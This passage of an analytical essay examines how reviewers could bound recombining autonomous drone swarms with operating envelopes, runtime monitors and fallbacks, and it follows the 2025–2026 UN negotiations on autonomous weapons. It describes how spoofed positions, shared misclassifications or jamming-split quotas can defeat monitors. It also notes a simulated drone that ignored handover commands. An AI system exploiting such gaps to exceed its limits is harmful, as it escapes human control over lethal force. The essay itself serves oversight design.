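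Buchan would require especially strict conditions if engineers could not show that an AI system was explainable, predictable and secure. Reviewers might allow it only for defense, only in stable environments or only under direct human control. If those restrictions were technically impossible or did not solve the problem, the state could not field the weapon.

AULA, the register proposed by Blycha and colleagues, includes the most detailed design for enforcing limits. A planner writes an ordinary military order and pairs its paragraphs with rules that a computer can check. Each rule gives a condition, the action it permits or forbids, and any required notice. In a fictional exercise, a rescue drone flies through mountains where it is likely to lose its radio link. Four rules run on a chip in the drone, which blocks any maneuver that would break them, and two more run in the control system.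 If the drone is out of contact when it reaches a limit in the plan, it is no longer authorized to continue.

Blycha and colleagues suggest limits on the area, time period and target types for armed systems. Their fictional exercise involves one unarmed drone, so it does not address how several armed drones would share a limit.

### Models from civil regulation

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. Regulators approve an aircraft for a range of speeds, altitudes, weights and loads, and pilots must stay within it. Test pilots fly near the edges instead of trying every combination. On some aircraft, computers enforce the limits. In normal flight, for instance, an Airbus A320's computers prevent pilots from banking more than 67 degrees.

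Testing near the edges works partly because a wing that can bear a heavy load can also bear a lighter one. Fewer such guarantees hold for groups of drones. In the earlier false-confirmation example, adding a second relay could turn a harmless error into an attack.

Automated cars are a closer parallel to Buchan's vehicle. Their developers specify an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which the car can drive itself. A highly automated car that reaches the edge of this domain must stop safely by itself if no human takes over.

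*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American policy on cars and weapons. It reports that the transportation department's guidance no longer assumed that a car needed human control, although many states disagreed. The Pentagon's requirement that weapons stop or ask the operator dates from its 2012 directive. A car can often stop at the roadside, but a flying drone carrying explosives has no equally simple way to stop.

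The regulation of medical software offers a model for handling changes made after approval. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, but generally needs one for other changes.

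This would suit an army that expected to retrain its drones' image-recognition software every few weeks, because the manufacturer would have time to test each update before releasing it. It is less suitable for role swaps, because the twelve drones change roles in flight and all the tests that justify a change must be done before launch.

### Defining the envelope

Five quantities can describe the drones' state at the moment of an attack. Let *c* be the configuration, *x* the positions of the drones and the target, *t* the minutes since launch, *k* the type of target, and *n* the number of engagements the group has made, including this one. An envelope *E* could then be:

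*E* = {(*c*, *x*, *t*, *k*, *n*) : *c* ∈ *C*, *x* ∈ *X*, *t* ≤ 40, *k* ∈ *K*, *n* ≤ 4}

The symbol ∈ means "belongs to". *X* might contain all positions inside a box of open country 2 kilometers on each side, and *K* might contain only tanks and self-propelled guns. *C* might require at least two search drones, at least one relay drone and no more than four strike drones, with a camera rating of at least 6 for every drone that supplies targets. The attack is inside the envelope only if it meets every condition. A fifth engagement would make *n* equal to 5 and so fall outside the envelope.

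At full strength, the three limits on roles allow 185 of the 455 possible mixes. The reviewer can approve these without listing them, but needs evidence that covers them all. If worse cameras always make mistakes more likely, tests of a camera rated 6 can support approval of better ones. The reviewer needs to consider the number of relays separately, because the launch configuration already has two and could produce a false confirmation. Engineers could prevent this by making the strike drones count a repeated sighting only once.

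Because of the camera rule, drone 11 takes off already barred from using drone 10's data, so a change in the last 20 seconds of its flight needs no new legal decision.

### The monitor and the fallback

A runtime monitor is a program that checks each proposed action against the envelope before the drones carry it out. For example, the drones' main software might propose that drone 11 attack a tank using drone 3's data. If the attack would stay inside the envelope, the monitor allows it. Otherwise, the monitor starts a fallback, a simple action that reviewers have already approved, such as turning back. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance.

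This approach is attractive mainly because the monitor and fallback can be much simpler than the software they restrain. Engineers can often prove that a short program will block a fifth engagement if its count is correct, even if they cannot prove how a learned program will behave.

The monitor must act before the drones reach a limit. Suppose a drone is flying toward the edge of the box at 20 meters per second and needs five seconds to turn, during which it could travel 100 meters. If its measured position may be off by 15 meters and the monitor checks it only once a second, the drone could be 15 meters closer to the edge than it appears and fly another 20 meters between checks. The monitor therefore has to order the turn at least 135 meters from the edge.

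*R* is the smaller set of states from which the fallback can keep the group inside *E*. The monitor should allow an action only if the result is in *R*, because a drone can be inside *E* but no longer able to avoid leaving it. The Pentagon's word "recoverable" adds this requirement to "allowable".

Different limits need different checks and fallbacks:

| Limit | What the monitor checks | Fallback |
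|---|---|---|
| Camera rated at least 6 | Sender and rating in each target message | Wait for another source |
| Inside the box | Position, speed and possible error | Turn back |
| At most 40 minutes | Clock | Leave in time to get home |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns only | Label from the image-recognition software | Ask the operator, or break off without a link |
| At most four engagements | Number already made | Make no more attacks |

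The ICRC blog post *Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence* lists 16 elements for reviewers to consider and treats testing and monitoring as part of deciding which limits to impose. If no sensor can reliably check a limit, the reviewer has to choose another limit or leave the decision to a person.

The best evidence for runtime assurance comes from crewed aircraft. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. By the early 2020s it had saved at least ten pilots. This is strong evidence that a runtime monitor can work in service, but avoiding the ground is unusually well suited to a monitor because the terrain does not move and climbing away from it is nearly always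 safe.

Tests of the X-62A, a modified F-16, involved more complicated software. Between December 2022 and September 2023, an American team flew it 21 times under AI control and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software. In practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, the safety pilots on board never had to take over. This shows that developers can change flight software quickly when an aircraft has other safeguards. The tests are weaker evidence about rare failures, since even 21 faultless flights would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 13%.

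Fallbacks can also fail. Early in takeoff, the drone that Chambers and colleagues simulated ignored commands to hand control to its pilot. Testers therefore need to trigger the fallback in every mode of operation, including those where nobody expects to need it.

### How a limit of four becomes eight

Suppose each of the four strike drones carries two small bombs, each bomb dropped counts as one engagement, and the envelope allows the whole group four engagements. While the drones are in contact, they share a count. When Drone 9 drops the first bomb, every drone changes its count from zero to one. All of them stop dropping bombs when the count reaches four.

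Now suppose the enemy jams the radio before any attack and splits the drones into two groups, with drones 9 and 10 in the north and drones 11 and 12 in the south. Each group can count only its own attacks, so each drops four bombs and then stops. Together they have made eight engagements, even though every monitor applied the limit correctly to the count it had.

If all the drones have counted *a* engagements when they split into *m* groups, the total can reach *a* + *m*(4 − *a*), provided they have enough bombs. With two groups, a split after two engagements allows six in all, and a split after three allows five.

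Engineers can prevent this by dividing the quota before launch. If each strike drone receives one permit and must use it up to drop a bomb, the group cannot exceed four engagements however it splits. But some permits may then be in the wrong place. Suppose four targets appear, each equally likely to be in the north or the south. The northern and southern groups have two permits each, so they can attack all four targets only if two appear on each side, which has a probability of 37.5%. On average, they can attack 3.25 of the four. If every strike drone is isolated in its own quarter of the area, the average falls to about 2.7.

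The drones could reduce this waste by passing permits to one another while they are in contact. Drone 9 must delete its permit before sending it to drone 11, because if it kept the permit until drone 11 confirmed receipt, a lost confirmation would leave both drones with it. If the message carrying the permit is lost, the permit disappears and the group can make one fewer attack.

When a drone is destroyed, its permit is lost. The other drones cannot safely issue a replacement, because they cannot tell whether a silent drone has been shot down or is only out of range. Permits that expire would help. If drone 12's permit expired at 10:20 and the drones' clocks never differed by more than a minute, the others could replace the permit after 10:21.

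Another solution is to require seven of the original twelve drones to approve each strike. Two separate groups cannot both have seven members, so at most one could continue attacking. But if the drones split six and six, or the enemy shot down six of them, none of them could attack.

Limits on individual drones do not always limit the group. Each drone can check its own position, and if every drone stays inside the box, the whole group does too. But limits per drone may not cap the group's total. A limit of four engagements per drone still allows the group to use all eight bombs, and a limit of 40 minutes per drone allows the group to remain over a village all day if fresh drones keep arriving. Distances can also add up, so twelve drones in a line could stretch for 11 kilometers even if each stayed within 1 kilometer of its neighbor.

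AULA would allow overall ceilings for a collection of AI agents. Blycha and colleagues intend these partly as a safeguard against agents that copy themselves. For the twelve drones, such a ceiling would work during jamming only if the engineers had also decided how the drones would share it.

### Legal rules without a number

Some legal rules cannot be turned into limits that a monitor can measure. Proportionality is the clearest case, because no sensor measures military advantage. The ICRC says people cannot delegate such judgments to a machine process.

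A reviewer might use a measurable substitute, such as forbidding strikes within 100 meters of any building on the map. That would rule out many dangerous attacks. It would also forbid a lawful strike on a tank beside an abandoned barn, while allowing a strike on a tank beside a family sheltering in an orchard. Increasing the distance to 300 meters would still leave the family unprotected, because the map does not show people.

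The objection shows that being inside the envelope is not enough to make an attack lawful, but envelopes are still useful. A commander who knows that the drones will attack at most four tanks, in open country and within 40 minutes, has far fewer possibilities to judge than one who releases them without limits. She still has to ask whether civilians might enter the area and whether four attacks would be proportionate. If she cannot answer these questions for the whole 40 minutes, she should shorten the mission or keep a person in control of each strike.

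### When the monitor misjudges the boundary

A monitor also depends on sensors, which an enemy has good reason to deceive. The 135-meter margin allows for a position error of 15 meters. If false satellite signals shift a drone's apparent position by 300 meters, it could attack well outside the box without its monitor detecting a violation. Drones that rely on the same signals could all make the same error.

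In an earlier version of its position paper, the ICRC lists hacking, spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the dangers of using autonomous weapons in war. It considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict because these dangers are less common in peacetime. A monitor may therefore perform better in peacetime trials than it would in war.

Engineers can compare satellite positions with another source, such as landmarks that the drone's camera recognizes, and start the fallback if the two disagree. This makes a wrongful strike less likely but gives the enemy an easy way to stop an attack, because jamming or false signals would send the drones home. A reviewer should usually prefer that risk, since a canceled attack endangers fewer civilians than one in the wrong place, although the army might then decide the weapon was not worth buying.

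Target types are harder to check than positions. If the updated image-recognition software labels a tractor as a tank, a monitor that relies on the same label will let the drones attack the tractor, because tanks are on the approved list. A second program with different training might catch some of these errors, but it will catch few if both programs rely on the same misleading feature, such as large tires.

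### Choosing the width

Approving a wide envelope can mean approving almost any configuration. If *C* included every configuration the software could form, the reviewer would again be approving "a group that reorganizes itself". One way for the army's lawyers to test their envelope is to name possible configurations that it excludes. If they cannot name any, it places no limit on recombination. The three limits on roles exclude 270 of the 455 mixes at full strength, and the camera rule excludes many links within the other 185.

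An envelope that is too narrow removes the military benefit. On the earlier assumption of a 10% chance of losing each drone, an envelope that required all twelve would stop the group in about 72% of missions. Allowing two losses would reduce that to 11%, and allowing three to less than 3%. But reviewers would also need evidence for the smaller groups. With no limits on roles, adding groups of ten and eleven raises the number of possible mixes from 455 to 1,105, and adding groups of nine raises it to 1,325.

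The safety margin also takes up a larger share of a small area. In a box 2 kilometers wide, keeping 135 meters from every edge leaves about 75% of the area usable. In a box 500 meters wide, it leaves only 21%. The drones would be least useful in towns, where tight boundaries matter most, unless engineers could improve their navigation or make them turn faster.

Reviewers can set wider limits for some missions than for others. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a single standard of human control for every autonomous weapon would be too strict for some and too permissive for others. They suggest that milder control may be enough for certain defensive weapons and for weapons in very limited environments. Copeland's functional review, described in a Lieber Institute post, includes deciding how much human control a weapon needs to be lawful. A reviewer could therefore let the twelve drones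 choose among tanks in an empty desert but require an operator to approve each target near a village.

The envelope should be no wider than the evidence supports. Vestner and Borgesano caution in their Lieber Institute post that simulations still do not reproduce reality well, so limits that rest mainly on simulation need larger margins. An army could start with a narrow envelope and widen it after trials, with a new review each time.

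### When stopping causes harm

A fallback can be dangerous even if it works as designed. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over would have been reasonable after many collisions, but the software had misclassified this one.

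An armed drone has even fewer safe options. If it lands, civilians may find the explosives. If it flies home, it may crash on the way, and if it destroys itself in the air, falling fragments may hit people. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to have a means of deactivation and, where necessary, self-destruction or self-neutralization, which makes a munition harmless without blowing it up. Reviewers should test these actions as carefully as attacks because they can also injure people.

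Stopping can also leave people unprotected. Suppose the twelve drones are defending a field hospital against attack drones and have already engaged four when a fifth arrives. The limit that protected civilians during an offensive mission now stops the drones from defending the hospital. A reviewer could set a higher limit for defense against uncrewed aircraft if the monitor could distinguish the two missions. It would be safest for a person to select the mission before launch, so that the drones could not switch to the higher limit themselves.

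A fallback that is safe for one drone may be unsafe for twelve. If all the drones reach the 40-minute limit together and fly to the same landing site, they may collide. If the relay drones run low on power and leave early, the strike drones may lose contact with the operator while still carrying bombs. Because the group's configuration changes when some drones leave under the fallback, the envelope must also cover the smaller groups that remain.

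## Whether national reviews are enough and what states are negotiating

Other countries would have no way of knowing whether a government had reviewed the twelve drones as a group, set sensible operating limits and tested every fallback. A less careful government could approve the same drones without limits and would not have to explain its decision to anyone.

Only about one in ten parties to the Protocol has confirmed that it conducts reviews, and states that conduct them seldom publish the results. States also judge their own weapons. In Britain, Australia and the United States, the department that buys a weapon employs the lawyers who review it.

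Review standards also differ between states. Suppose a company sells identical sets of twelve drones to two armies. The first army's reviewers require a minimum camera rating of 6, while the second's approve every configuration the software can form. Drone 11 would reject drone 10's data in the first army and accept it in the second, although both governments had reviewed the same weapon under the same article. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

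Military competition may also put pressure on reviewers to loosen a weapon's operating limits, because an army with strict limits will sometimes break off attacks that an enemy with looser ones would carry out. A common rule would relieve that pressure only if the enemy also accepted it.

### Why the ICRC wants new rules

The ICRC already interprets existing law as prohibiting some autonomous weapons, but it still considers a new treaty necessary. In its position paper, first published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, it argues that present restraint may not last. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians, but the ICRC sees them loosening these limits as swarms and AI targeting spread. Much of the restraint is only practice, so an army can abandon it without changing any law. The ICRC also thinks that developers and users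 need clearer rules, and that new practices will be hard to reverse once many armies have adopted them.

It cites earlier treaties. States banned certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995 before armies used them widely, but they banned anti-personnel mines only after restrictions had failed to prevent great harm. The comparison with blinding lasers is imperfect because a laser designed to blind is one kind of weapon, whereas autonomy is a way of operating many kinds, some of which navies have relied on for years.

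The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose behavior people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only under limits and with effective human supervision. In a working paper for the UN expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed that these other weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

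These rules would protect civilians from a bad recombination mainly by keeping the drones away from them. If the twelve drones could attack only tanks in places without civilians, no inhabited house would be within drone 10's 15-meter error. The rules would also stop the army from using the drones near a village, even if every search drone had an excellent camera.

### Why some states disagree

Russia told the September meeting that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. It argued that such weapons can reduce harm and that each state should decide how people control them.

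The United States made a more practical argument in a working paper of November 4, 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the United States prefers a non-binding document because states could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes. The United States also argued that autonomous functions can lower the risk to civilians if forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

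The point about revision is valid for technical figures. If a treaty required a camera rating of 6, diplomats might have to reopen it whenever engineers changed the scale. But a treaty could require states to decide before launch which machines may supply targets, and leave the figures to a document that is easier to amend.

Some states hold no reviews even though Article 36 is binding. A non-binding text seems less likely to help with these states, but supporters of a treaty should also worry, since governments could neglect a second binding rule as easily as the first.

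Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part. If the main makers of drone swarms stayed out of a treaty, it would restrict only the armies already most willing to accept limits.

The rules on attacks already apply regardless of which drone supplied the target data, so recombination leaves a narrower gap than this dispute might suggest. States have not agreed on what a reviewer must examine before the drones take off, but they could settle that in either a treaty or a non-binding document.

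### The December 2025 draft

States have negotiated mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements for a possible instrument. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, contains wording that had provisional consensus, but no part would be final until the whole was final.

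The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology. The combination must be able to identify a target, select it and attack it while no operator intervenes in those tasks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks, lists "functionally" among the chair's additions to the text.

This wording favors treating the twelve drones as one system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains that the wording implied a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the system, because the battery can fire without it.

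When drones can replace one another, it makes more sense to ask whether the weapon needs a function, in this case finding targets, and then to include every drone that can perform it. A lawyer who applied that test strictly to each drone could conclude that no search drone belongs to the system. Drone 11 does not need drone 2, because ten other drones could supply targets instead, and the same is true of each of those ten.

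The draft also calls on states to limit the types of target, duration, area and "number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". The envelope for the twelve drones sets all four limits. However, the clause does not specify which drones' engagements are counted together. If jamming splits the group, each part might be a separate system with its own quota. It is also unclear whether a drone that joins late brings a new time limit.

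None of these limits concerns the source of the target data. Drone 11 could use drone 10's poor data to attack a self-propelled gun beside a house and still comply with all four. The draft lists the limits as examples of ways to control a weapon's effects, so a reviewer could reasonably add a minimum camera rating.

The clause on mission parameters comes closest to addressing recombination. Under it, states should ensure that these parameters cannot "significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through learning in real time. The draft does not define mission parameters. If they are only the area, time and targets that the commander chose, drone 10 can replace drone 2 without changing any of them. If they include the accuracy of target data, the swap makes that accuracy five times worse. This change would be significant beside an inhabited house but would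 hardly matter in an empty desert.

The meaning of "human intervention" is just as uncertain. Suppose the software requires the operator to approve each swap but does not show her the new camera's margin of error. When she approves a swap, she has intervened without knowing the most important fact. If approval before launch also counts, engineers could comply by putting the bidding formula in the mission plan, because the drones would then be following their parameters when they swapped roles.

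A further clause calls for review of modifications that "have a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This clearly covers the retrained classifier that mistakes ten times as many tractors for tanks. It could also cover the lighter airframe that lets drone 10 win the search role. It is less clear whether the clause covers a swap in flight, because it does not specify whether only people can make a modification. As with the British rule, the sensible reading is that it does not require a review at every swap.

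The clause on modifications requires compliance only with IHL, whereas the one on initial legal reviews covers all international law. Like Article 36, the clause on initial reviews applies to study, development, acquisition and adoption, but it leaves out methods of warfare. An army's decision to let its existing drones swap roles for the first time might therefore fall outside both clauses.

Both clauses use "should", and the draft presents them as steps for states to take "in addition to their legal obligations", even though Article 36 already obliges many states to review weapons. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete that phrase and turn the text into a binding instrument.

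### What changed in the final report

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The new definition refers to weapons and components "operating together" instead of being functionally integrated. The chair said the new wording meant much the same and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this, pointing out that in a network, circumstances may determine which machine finds a target, which confirms it and which attacks. The combination that counts as the weapon system is therefore "not static and cannot necessarily be determined in advance".

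Sari's description fits the twelve drones well. Under the new wording, drone 10 belongs to the system once it supplies drone 11, and so does a borrowed British search drone. The lawyer who applied the necessity test literally could no longer exclude them. But Sari also warns that states might have to review equipment that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, only because it could feed data into an attack. The definition brings more machines into the review but doesn't specify which combinations the reviewer should examine.

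The definition also depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript of September 4, the chair explained that neither the purpose of a design nor its main function matters. A group of weapons that normally waits for its operator, but can attack without her if the link fails, would meet this part of the definition. The Pentagon, by contrast, can treat such a weapon as semi-autonomous if it intends to use only the mode that waits for the operator.

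The report's definition excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific targets and the timing. The chair said this exclusion covers choosing a particular formation, but not choosing a general class within which the system picks its own targets. An attack in which a commander selects one column of trucks and the moment to strike it would therefore seem to fall outside the definition. If the drones then lost their links and the software sent them to a column she had never seen, the definition would apply to them.

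The group also revised the wording on self-modification. On September 3, the chair told delegates that he had replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" because the earlier terms were ambiguous (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The new term may not be much clearer, since lawyers have argued for years over what counts as a material change to a weapon. Türkiye said for the record that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorized. On that view, the drones could swap roles freely if the approved plan allowed it.

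The text still covered legal reviews, and Peru was among the states that stressed the importance of reviewing modifications, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye's statement indicates that the paragraph on legal reviews used "must", which is stronger than the "should" used in December. But Türkiye added that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that the wording did not reflect settled customary law. On that view, "must" adds no duty for states that, like Türkiye, are not parties to Additional Protocol I.

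The December draft stated that countries "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully. This clause would have given reviews more force, because an army whose reviewers rejected the drones would have had to stop buying them as well as refrain from using them. The chair removed the clause on September 3 because some delegations objected to treaty language, and he suggested that later negotiations might return to it.

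Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly found that the report did not reflect all the group's progress, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that had supported using the draft elements as a basis for negotiations.

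### The November 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what should follow. They endorsed the elements and told the expert group to draft an instrument, which need not be binding. Going by 日本時事新聞's description of the options, the decision combined one proposal's deadline with another's shorter meeting time.

| Proposal or decision | Outcome | Deadline | Meeting days |
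|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five other states | New protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument, legal force undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

The group must specify how IHL applies to these weapons, identify measures that would help states comply, and consider whether the law needs further development. It must also recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Its next session begins on March 1, 2027.

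Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly can decide by majority, but one objection is enough to block a decision in the CCW, which works by consensus.

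Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a critical account of the last night of the talks. At about 2 a.m. on November 21, delegates were considering a text that would have told the group to "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected those words. By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker result to American and Russian opposition.

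The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could do so without Russian or American consent, but Russia and the United States would probably not join the treaty.

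The mandate is some progress, because the group will now write an instrument instead of listing what one might contain. It also leaves room to deal with recombination. Under "measures that would help states comply", delegates could propose that reviews specify which machines may supply targets to which weapons. They could adopt that measure even without agreeing on a ban.

### Opening up national reviews

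States could improve their reviews without waiting for 2028. The December draft encourages them to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the final report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

Much of the information reviewers need from one another falls outside those categories. Without revealing the accuracy of drone 10's camera, they could explain whether they treat a group of drones as one weapon, how they choose configurations to test, how many losses they consider normal and which changes lead to a new review. Officials could also practice on invented cases, as they did at four workshops that UNIDIR planned for the expert group's final session, listed on the UNODA meeting page.

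Incidents are more sensitive. The December draft would require states to have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations, but not to inform other countries. If one army discovered that its drones mistook tractors for tanks, another army flying the same model might learn of the fault only after its own drones made the same mistake.

Governments could also publish short summaries of their reviews. Britain, for instance, could announce that it had reviewed a group of up to twelve drones as a single weapon system, that it had restricted which drones could supply targets, and that a new type of camera would require another review. It could keep secret the minimum camera rating a drone needs to supply targets, because an enemy who knew that only three drones met it could end the attack by shooting down those three. Outsiders could not judge from the summary whether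 the limits were strict enough, but they could tell whether anyone had reviewed the group, which is impossible at present for most swarms.

Independent engineers with security clearance could examine what a summary leaves out, including the bidding formula, the test missions and the operational logs. The government would still choose the engineers, and many of the best qualified may work for drone manufacturers. The engineers' advice would have more influence if they could record a disagreement in the review file and the official who overruled them had to answer it in writing.

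Allies may be the easiest outsiders to admit to a national review, since countries that plan to link their drones already need each other's test results. They could also ask the manufacturers for the data together, because a joint request would be harder for a company to refuse than a request from one small customer.
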